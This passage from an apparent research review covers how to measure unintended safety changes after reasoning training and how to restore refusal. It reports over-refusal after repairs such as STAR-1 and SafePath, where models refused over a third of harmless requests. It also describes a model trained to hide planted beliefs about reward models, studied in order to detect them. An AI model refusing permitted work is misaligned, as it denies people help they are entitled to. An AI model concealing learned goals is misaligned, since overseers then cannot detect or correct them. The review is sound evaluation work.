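The judge added little variation. When Latif and colleagues had it grade the responses from the second run five times, it gave the same verdict all five times in 98.7 per cent of cases. Repeatedly grading one set of responses therefore can't replace generating new ones. When they sampled eight responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, the difference between the models shrank to −0.2 points (95 per cent interval from −1.9 to +1.6).

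Extra samples reduce only part of the noise. If p is the chance that a given prompt draws an unsafe response, and the test takes K responses to each prompt, then

variance of a prompt's average = variance of p across prompts + (average of p(1 − p)) / K

Suppose a model never responds unsafely to half of 200 prompts and responds unsafely to the other half 30 per cent of the time. The standard error of the overall unsafe-response rate is 2.5 percentage points with one response per prompt, 1.3 with eight, and 1.1 with an unlimited number. Beyond about eight responses per prompt, adding prompts is more useful than sampling more responses.

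Using the same prompts for both models removes much of the remaining noise, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. In this example, if training changed nothing, the standard error of the difference with eight responses would be 1.9 points with separate sets of prompts and 1.1 points with a shared set.

The analysis has to preserve this pairing, for example by bootstrapping over prompts. Each repetition draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, keeps every response to each chosen prompt from both models, and calculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval.

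### Sixteen lost and six gained

With one response per prompt, there is a simpler paired test. Latif and colleagues gave the same two models 200 mathematics problems. The original solved 93.0 per cent and the tuned version 88.0 per cent:

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 170 | 16 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 8 |

The 178 problems on which the models agree don't show which is better. If tuning had made no difference, each of the other 22 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the probability of six or fewer gains would be 110,056 / 4,194,304, or 2.6 per cent. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.052, which is the result of the exact McNemar test. An unpaired test gives p = 0.088 for the same data.

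Accuracy probably fell, by an amount that could be trivial or serious. A simple 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −9.5 to −0.5 points, which just excludes zero. The p-value of 0.052 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but that doesn't mean the two models are equally good.

Results on individual problems give more information about the cause. Of the 16 problems the model no longer solved after tuning, it gave no final answer on 14. It may reason about mathematics as well as before but fail to finish more often, which a developer would fix differently from a loss of mathematical ability. Harmon and colleagues also compared answers question by question to measure forgetting, and the same records can be used to look for its cause.

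### Measuring what no change looks like

Xu and colleagues recommend measuring how large a change the test shows when the model hasn't changed, which they call a measured null. To obtain it, a developer runs the starting model through the whole evaluation again. The developer then calculates every statistic as if the second run came from a trained model, so any change that appears is an artefact.

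On 200 mathematics problems, with one greedy answer each, the unchanged model appeared to lose nine and gain six. In a trained model, the same result would suggest that training had removed three abilities for every two it added. With 128 samples per problem and a rule that ignored small changes in accuracy around 50 per cent, the unchanged model appeared to lose one problem and gain none.

Measuring the null, an unchanged model's score, only once can also mislead. The researchers also counted a problem as newly within reach if the starting model failed it in all 128 attempts and the trained model later solved it. By this rule, an unchanged model newly reached 7 of 25 competition problems. All seven were single lucky successes, so requiring two successes cut the count to zero. One trained model then scored 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent, which looked like a small real gain over a null of zero.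 But when the researchers compared 11 separate evaluations of the unchanged model with one another, the null averaged 5.8 per cent, more than the trained model's score.

Estimates of that null ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 per cent across all possible selections of four of the 11 evaluations. Keeping the estimate within two percentage points of the result from all 11 required nine evaluations. A team that trains several versions from one starting model may already have some of these, because it usually evaluates the starting model at the beginning of each run.

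The same study shows how easily a small test can produce a false alarm about safety. With 10 prompts, one self-trained model's refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 percentage points, equivalent to one prompt switching entirely from refusal to compliance. The researchers then wrote a 50-prompt version, sampled four responses to each prompt, and ran it three times on the same stored checkpoints. In those runs, the model's refusal rate fell by 5, 1 and 0.5 percentage points.

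For a second model, the changes in refusal were −0.015, −0.115 and −0.005. Taken alone, the middle result is statistically significant and suggests that training lowered refusal by 11.5 points, but the runs before and after it show almost no change. Both models were trained by SFT on their own solutions, the first on those that matched the known answer and the second on those that agreed with a majority vote. The figures therefore aren't evidence about RLVR, but results from an RLVR run evaluated in the same way would be subject to the same noise.

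The test used 200 responses, four to each prompt, but responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. Allowing for this raised the standard error of the refusal rate from about 0.03 to about 0.05. With that standard error, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change only if the change was at least 9 to 12 percentage points. Halving the detectable change would take four times as many prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that any real change was smaller than about 11 points. This may be slightly optimistic, because the interval for the middle run extends to a fall of 19.6 points.

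A claim about a training method needs several training runs, because results can vary with the random seed. When the researchers trained with the majority-vote method three times, changing only the seed, accuracy on a shared set of problems rose by 4.0 points once and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points the other two times. Repeating an evaluation on one checkpoint doesn't measure this variation, so a single before-and-after test can show only how that checkpoint changed.

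### Asking a language model what changed

All these tests check for changes that someone has already thought of. Model diffing methods search for unexpected ones. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs only the models' outputs.

In one test, two models answered the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A third model listed the differences between each pair of responses. Software then grouped similar differences, and the third model summarised each group as a one-sentence hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". A judge then checked each hypothesis against responses to 500 new prompts, without knowing which model was supposed to show the difference.

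On a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method found that the model gave unethical or dangerous advice more generally. The judge saw this difference on only 3.4 per cent of the new prompts, but each time the fine-tuned model gave the worse advice. The method also found that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it detected an increase in the use of tables, and a separate count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

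Comparing outputs missed the main change in a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. The comparison instead reported shorter, poorer answers and invented facts, which were real side effects. The assumption about gender rarely affected responses to these prompts, so the outputs contained little evidence of it. Kempf and colleagues found that a second method, which relied on features inside a separate reader model, also missed the change.

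Tests could miss a change in refusal in the same way if few of the prompts call for refusal. Adding some borderline and harmful requests to the ordinary ones would make such a change much easier to find.

### Looking at tokens the model didn't choose

A model's output shows only the tokens it generated, but training also changes the probabilities of all the others. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the same name that looks for patterns in those changes. It needs the logits of the starting model and the trained model on the same text, which can be ordinary web pages unrelated to the training. At each position, the method subtracts the starting model's logit for every token from the trained model's and records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. The recommended settings use 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists. The method then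 counts how often each token appears in these lists and ranks the 100 most frequent.

The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. The ranking included tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The tokens in the ranking also varied with the text used. Spanish and multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

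The method missed up to two-thirds of the beliefs. Its results are clues more than findings, since a word such as "chocolate" doesn't show how the model treats that subject. Kocher and colleagues also gave the rankings to an AI agent that could question both models. The agent identified the subject of the training more accurately with the rankings than without them.

Diff Mining requires both models to use the same tokenizer, which is rarely a problem when one was fine-tuned from the other. On a reasoning-trained model, the top-ranked tokens might well be words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which would show only that the training had worked. Running the method on harmful requests followed by refusals should be more informative, because the logits for "sorry" or "can't" could drop before the model's responses change. The standard method ranks only tokens whose logits rose, so to see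 this drop the developer would have to subtract the fine-tuned model's logits from the starting model's. Like the KL divergence from the starting model, such a drop would be a warning sign rather than a measurement of refusal.

### Comparing activations with a crosscoder

A crosscoder compares what happens inside the two models. It is a small network that takes both models' activations on the same text, usually from one middle layer, and learns a dictionary of features from which it can reconstruct them. Only a few features are active at a time, and each has one direction for the starting model and another for the trained model. The relative lengths of these directions show which model uses the feature:

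share = length in starting model / (length in starting model + length in trained model)

Equal lengths give 0.5, meaning both models use the feature equally. Lengths of 0.2 and 1.8 give 0.1, so the feature belongs almost entirely to the trained model.

Ordinary crosscoders often overlook small changes because they can reconstruct most of the activations using only features that the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models and reserved 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that might differ. The researchers tested it on ten models with known fine-tuning, strengthening or weakening three features from each to see whether the behaviour changed. They found a relevant feature in all ten models, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder.

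In the models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, the crosscoder found a second feature, linked to refusal. Strengthening it made both the starting model and the fine-tuned model refuse even harmless questions, while weakening it made them comply with harmful ones. Because the training data taught bad advice, a change in how the model refuses would be the kind of side effect a developer wants to find.

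The method worked less well on a model that had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Strengthening the feature in the starting model made it mention animals in general more often, and the effects on unrelated prompts were weak and inconsistent.

Kassem and colleagues also ran a null test on two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature's share stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect, so the method did not report a difference where none existed. It is still unknown whether the method would find an unintended change after reasoning training. All ten models had narrow, planted changes, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. RLVR on thousands of varied problems could alter many features at once, with refusal ranking well below the top three. Training the crosscoder also took about 200 million tokens, far more text than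 either of the other searches needs.

### A minimal plan for one RLVR run

Suppose a developer trains a chat model by RLVR on mathematics problems and wants to know what else changed. A small but adequate test could go as follows:

1. Save the starting model, one early checkpoint and the final model. Soubki and colleagues found that most of the change in their small model's internal features came within the first five updates.
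2. Fix the prompts, system prompt, chat format, temperature, token limit and judge, and decide how large a change in each behaviour would matter.
3. Collect 1,250 prompts, divided as in the table below, and sample eight responses to each.
4. Evaluate the starting model three times and the trained model once. This takes 40,000 responses, plus 10,000 for the early checkpoint.
5. Record missing answers, and have a second judge label the responses to harmful requests.
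6. Calculate intervals by a bootstrap over prompts, and compare them with the gaps between the three runs of the starting model.
7. Compare outputs on 1,000 ordinary prompts and run Diff Mining. Test anything suspicious on new prompts.

The results below are invented, and the starting model's figures are averages of its three runs. Rates are percentages, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

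| Prompts | Measure | Before | After | Change (95% interval) | Largest gap between starting-model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful requests | Unsafe answer | 10.0 | 13.5 | +3.5 (+1.2 to +5.8) | 0.8 |
| 250 harmless requests from XSTest | Refusal | 6.0 | 5.6 | −0.4 (−1.9 to +1.1) | 0.6 |
| 200 unanswerable questions | Abstention | 30 | 12 | −18 (−23 to −13) | 1.5 |
| 200 answerable questions | Abstention | 5 | 2 | −3 (−5 to −1) | 0.7 |
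| 150 stored facts | Correct answer | 52 | 53 | +1 (−3 to +5) | 1.6 |
| 50 questions with a false premise | Invented answer | 40 | 58 | +18 (+8 to +28) | 3.0 |
| 100 requests without permission | Disclosure | 60 | 66 | +6 (−1 to +13) | 2.2 |
| 100 requests with permission | Disclosure | 92 | 93 | +1 (−3 to +5) | 1.4 |

With eight independent measures, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will cross the usual 5 per cent threshold even if nothing has changed. Dividing the threshold by eight corrects for this and makes each interval about 40 per cent wider. The increase in unsafe answers remains significant after this correction, but its size is uncertain, with an interval from +0.3 to +6.7. Unsafe answers rose by roughly a third, while over-refusal hardly changed.

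The clearest damage is to abstention. After fine-tuning, the model answers most of the unanswerable questions and invents far more answers to questions with a false premise. It recalls hardly any more facts, so it is guessing more often.

It is still unclear whether disclosure without permission rose. The interval includes zero but also a rise of 13 points, which would matter to anyone who puts customer records in a prompt. Four times as many prompts would narrow the interval to about 3.5 points on either side. If the rise was still about 6 points, the developer could be fairly confident that it was real. To attribute it to the training recipe and not just this checkpoint, the developer would also need to repeat the training run with at least two more seeds.

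## Restoring refusal and what it costs

A developer who finds that a reasoning model has stopped refusing can train it to refuse again. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, March 2025) showed that this works, but that the model can lose much of its reasoning ability. Later studies restored refusal with less loss of reasoning, though several of these studies left out a test that would have shown another drawback.

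### The safety tax

Huang and colleagues trained all the parameters of s1.1-32B by SFT on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, and compared two kinds of response. In DirectRefusal, which they built, a short fixed reasoning trace leads straight to a refusal. In SafeChain, an existing dataset, a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote long traces that work through each request. They measured reasoning accuracy as the average accuracy on AIME, MATH500 and GPQA.

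| Model | Unsafe rate | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated unsafe answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model s1.1 was made from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left the unsafe rate well above the chat model's. Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy the safety tax and suggest it may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

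The comparison slightly favours DirectRefusal, because its requests come from BeaverTails, which also supplied the test prompts. SafeChain also gave a poor trade-off on LIMO, another 32-billion-parameter model, whose GPQA score fell 8 points while its unsafe rate rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Both methods needed little computing time, 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain on eight GPUs.

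DirectRefusal may do so much damage because it teaches the model to stop reasoning. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained four models on refusals with completely empty traces. One model's MATH500 accuracy fell from 92.2 to 52.2 per cent, and another's coding score fell from 63.9 to 25.9. The other two lost little. None of the four had drops this large when the refusals included some reasoning, even just a short passage or a filled-in checklist of harms.

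### A much smaller change to the weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data and changed how training alters the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α sets the correction's size. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so for a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

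They argue that refusal needs only a small change because a single direction can largely control it in chat models. Full fine-tuning changes the weights in many more directions, some of which presumably matter for reasoning. In most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, they measured a stable rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry most of a change) between 40 and 100.

They tested two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the best LoRA checkpoints reasoned better than the unrepaired model on all the benchmarks and scored about 0.03 lower on safety than full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 14-billion-parameter model became about as safe as under full fine-tuning but consistently lost a little reasoning ability. A LoRA rank of 1 was enough, and correcting only the middle layers worked nearly as well as correcting all of them.

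The researchers evaluated a checkpoint after each of ten passes through the data. Picking the best of these ten noisy scores makes a method look better than it is, so the small loss in the larger model is probably the more realistic guide.

### A thousand reasoned refusals

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) changed the data instead in *STAR-1*. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm, each with a written policy. DeepSeek-R1 then received each request with the relevant policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 received the top score on all three, and the researchers chose a varied set of 1,000 from these.

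They used it for supervised fine-tuning of all the parameters in five models distilled from R1. The unsafe rate is averaged over four benchmarks, and reasoning accuracy over five.

| Model | Unsafe rate | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 64.2 → 9.7% | 44.2 → 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 54.6 → 6.7% | 60.4 → 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 44.3 → 5.4% | 56.3 → 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 35.5 → 4.4% | 70.2 → 68.8% |
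| Qwen 32B | 31.6 → 3.9% | 74.8 → 76.1% |

Reasoning scores fall by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 31 for DirectRefusal on s1.1-32B. Individual changes this small mean little, since the models answered each question once and AIME has only 30 questions. The traces also mattered for safety. When the researchers deleted them from the training data and kept the refusals, the smallest model's unsafe rate fell only to 45.9 per cent.

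A lower learning rate, which makes each training update smaller, may explain part of the difference in how much reasoning ability was lost. Huang and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005, five times the rate used for STAR-1. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tried several rates on a 7-billion-parameter model and got the best balance of safety and reasoning at 0.000005. Higher rates made the model less safe and clearly worse at reasoning.

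### Rewarding safe responses

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) used STAR-1's requests but not its answers. The model wrote its own responses, a separate reward model scored each trace and answer together, and reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++ with a KL penalty) made high-scoring responses more likely. The reward came from a model's scores, so this isn't reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

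AIR-Bench measures the share of risky requests a model refuses. The last column is the average of the paper's scores on GPQA, MATH500 and two years of AIME.

| Model | Refuses, AIR-Bench | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26% | 54.5% |
| After SFT on STAR-1 | 59% | 54.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 66% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 40% | 67.7% |
| After SFT on STAR-1 | 51% | 68.1% |
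| After reinforcement learning | 58% | 68.5% |

Jia and colleagues argue that SFT harms reasoning and reinforcement learning doesn't. Their averages support the claim about reinforcement learning, but SFT on STAR-1 didn't reduce average reasoning performance in either model. Reinforcement learning restored 7 points more refusal than STAR-1 in both models, though the repaired models still failed to refuse 34 and 42 per cent of the requests.

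Part of the advantage may come from training on text similar to the model's own output (on-policy data), as in the experiments on forgetting. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 answers, so they resemble what its own distillations would write. SFT on STAR-1 raised the 7-billion-parameter distillation's score on another safety test by 0.39, but raised the score of IBM's Granite, which was safer to begin with, by only 0.02. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety data from a DeepSeek distillation of similar size. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the method proposed in *ThinkSafe* adds an instruction to refuse, filters the model's own refusals with a safety classifier, and trains the model on those that remain.

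### Reactivating refusal from inside

SafeReAct, the repair method of Li and colleagues, needs no written refusals at all. It builds on their finding that removing reasoning neurons makes a model safer, and uses the pruned copy as a guide. Training adjusts small LoRA corrections in every fifth layer to minimise

α(1 − t/2T) × L_align + α(t/2T) × L_retain

where t is the current step, T the total number of steps and α a constant. L_align is the distance between the model's activations on harmful requests and those of the pruned copy, which also receives a reminder to avoid harmful content. L_retain is the distance from the original model's activations on worked mathematics problems. At the start, all the weight is on safety, and by the end the two terms count equally. Training took 300 steps on one GPU.

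Li and colleagues compared SafeReAct with SFT on the full SafeChain dataset, both using LoRA. Each cell gives results for the original model, the model after SafeChain and the model after SafeReAct, in that order.

| Model | Unsafe rate, JailbreakBench | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33 / 27 / 0% | 88 / 63 / 87% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45 / 8 / 1% | 92 / 71 / 91% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43 / 9 / 0% | 93 / 79 / 91% |
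| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 / 7 / 0% | 94 / 81 / 94% |

SafeReAct nearly eliminated unsafe answers and lowered scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 by no more than 2 points each. OpenThinker is the most relevant case because it started from an aligned chat model that already refused unsafe requests. The near-zero rates are probably a little too low, since JailbreakBench results also guided the pruning. On two 32-billion-parameter models, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 23 to 2 per cent and from 27 to 3 per cent.

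The middle figures count against the claim that LoRA is all a developer needs. Training on SafeChain lowered these models' GSM8K scores by 13 to 25 points even with LoRA, although this training used rank 16 and far more data than Xue and Mirzasoleiman used. Other groups found SafeChain much less harmful. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, Li and colleagues report a 13-point drop, Jia and colleagues report a 1-point drop, and Wang and colleagues report a 0.4-point rise after training on 40,000 examples. All three used nominally the same model, dataset and test, so the safety tax must depend heavily on how the training is run.

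### Thirty prompts and a temporary safety prompt

Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B with a method they call ESPG, which combines evolution strategies with a post-training guardrail. At each step, it makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and has Claude Opus 4.8 grade their responses. If copies with a slightly higher value for some weight tend to score well, the update raises that weight. A second term pulls the weights back towards the original model:

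new weights = old weights + α × update − αλ × (old weights − original weights)

The guardrail is a system prompt with instructions to assess each request, refuse harmful ones and help with the rest. It is needed because a model that always complies produces no safe responses for the method to favour. The researchers removed it for the final test, since people who download an open model may not use such a prompt.

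Half of the 30 training prompts were harmful and half harmless. For a harmful request, the grader marked the answer and the trace from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the answer counted for three-quarters of the reward. An answer marked 2 (worth 0.75) with a trace marked 4 (worth 0.25) would get a reward of 0.75 × 3/4 + 0.25 × 1/4 = 0.625. For harmless requests, more helpful answers got a higher reward, and a missing answer got zero.

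| Model | Unsafe rate, whole response | Accuracy, 200 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies without the pull-back | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

ESPG cut the unsafe rate by 5.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval 3.5 to 7.6), to about the 10.5 per cent of Qwen's chat model of the same size. The ESPG-trained model solved one fewer mathematics problem than the original, a difference well within the noise that Xu and colleagues measured in an unchanged model. The comparison with GRPO doesn't show which algorithm is better, because the GRPO run used 1,000 prompts and far fewer generated responses than the ESPG run.

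There are other reasons for caution. Latif and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed and used the same Claude model for grading in both training and testing. They had also checked earlier trial versions on the test prompts, and they did not measure over-refusal. The reward for helpfulness should discourage over-refusal, but 15 harmless prompts are not many to learn from.

### Harmless requests and harm that has to be inferred

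Some repairs cause a large amount of over-refusal that is easy to miss. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before and after two repairs, STAR-1 and SafePath. SafePath trains a model to begin its reasoning trace with a short safety primer. Both repaired models gave no harmful help when a request stated the harm outright. When the model had to infer the harm, 45 per cent of responses were unsafe after STAR-1 and 18 per cent after SafePath, compared with 66 per cent for the original model.

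The repaired models also refused many of the harmless requests in XSTest. Other groups used the same benchmark:

| Repair | Measured by | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | Fu and colleagues | 1.6% | 36.4% |
| SafePath | Fu and colleagues | 1.6% | 41.2% |
| Reasoned refusals plus 100 harmless prompts | Zhang, Loye and colleagues | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| SafeReAct | Li and colleagues | 2–3% | 3–4% |

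After STAR-1, the model refused over a third of these harmless requests and missed nearly half of the harm that had to be inferred. This suggests that it had partly learned to react to dangerous-sounding wording. The average loss of 1.1 points on reasoning tests does not reflect this, because mathematics and science questions rarely sound dangerous.

Adding harmless examples to the training data reduces over-refusal. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found over-refusal rates of up to 54.7 per cent without such examples and at most 12 per cent with 100 of them, though attacks succeeded slightly more often when they were included. Wang and colleagues made harmless requests that resembled those in STAR-1. Adding them to the training data reduced over-refusal across two models from 31.1 to 21.9 per cent but raised the average unsafe rate from 6.0 to 9.7 per cent.

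The low figures in the last two rows may be too favourable. Zhang, Loye and colleagues took their harmless training prompts from XSTest itself, although they tested on different ones. Li and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses evasions worded differently. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, like Jia and colleagues, evaluated only safety and reasoning, so over-refusal after their repairs is unknown.

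### Repairing afterwards or keeping safety data in the run

All of these repairs come after the reasoning training. A developer who controls that training could instead include safety examples from the start, and Yong and Bach found that surprisingly few were enough. They repeated the SFT that produced s1.1-7B, adding 50 safety examples from STAR-1 to the original 1,000 examples. The new model gave unsafe answers much less often, and its accuracy on GPQA and MATH-500 did not fall.

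Wang and colleagues used 20 times as many safety examples to restore refusal as Yong and Bach used to preserve it, but the studies started from different models, so this ratio doesn't measure how much more efficient prevention is. Yong and Bach started from a chat model that already refused harmful requests, whereas some of the R1 distillations that Wang and colleagues used may never have learned to refuse. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would need to train s1.1-7B on the same 50 examples after its reasoning fine-tuning, then compare it with Yong and Bach's model on harmful requests, harmless requests and reasoning.

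Xue and Mirzasoleiman doubt that prevention can work for reasoning models, because reasoning training is longer and changes the weights more than ordinary instruction tuning. Yong and Bach's result counts against this, but only for a short run on about 1,000 examples. Olmo 3 is a larger, less controlled case. Safety prompts made up about 4 per cent of the supervised fine-tuning data for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, close to Yong and Bach's 5 per cent. After that training, the model refused most harmful requests.

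The two approaches can also be combined. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repairs a model with reinforcement learning on safety, reasoning and harmless prompts together. Each update has a safety gradient and a reasoning gradient, the directions that most reduce the safety loss and the reasoning loss. If the two conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient. For example, if the reasoning gradient is (0, 1) and the safety gradient is (1, −1), the −1 would undo progress in reasoning, so the method uses (1, 0) for safety. Sun and colleagues report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models of up to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee for reasoning covers only very small steps and the reasoning problems in the training data.

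There is less evidence for RLVR, since Yong and Bach's experiment used SFT. The closest parallel is abstention, which Shi and colleagues largely restored in three of four models by making a tenth of the RLVR problems unanswerable. Training on harmful requests would need a different reward, because they have no correct answer to check. It would also need to include similar but harmless requests, so that a model couldn't earn a high reward by refusing everything.

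For a developer training a chat model by SFT, keeping safety data in the training run is the better first choice, because adding 50 examples takes almost no extra resources. Anyone who downloads a finished reasoning model can only use repair methods. Of these, SafeReAct has the best published combination of results on refusal, reasoning and over-refusal, but it still needs an independent test with a judge that can detect evasive answers.
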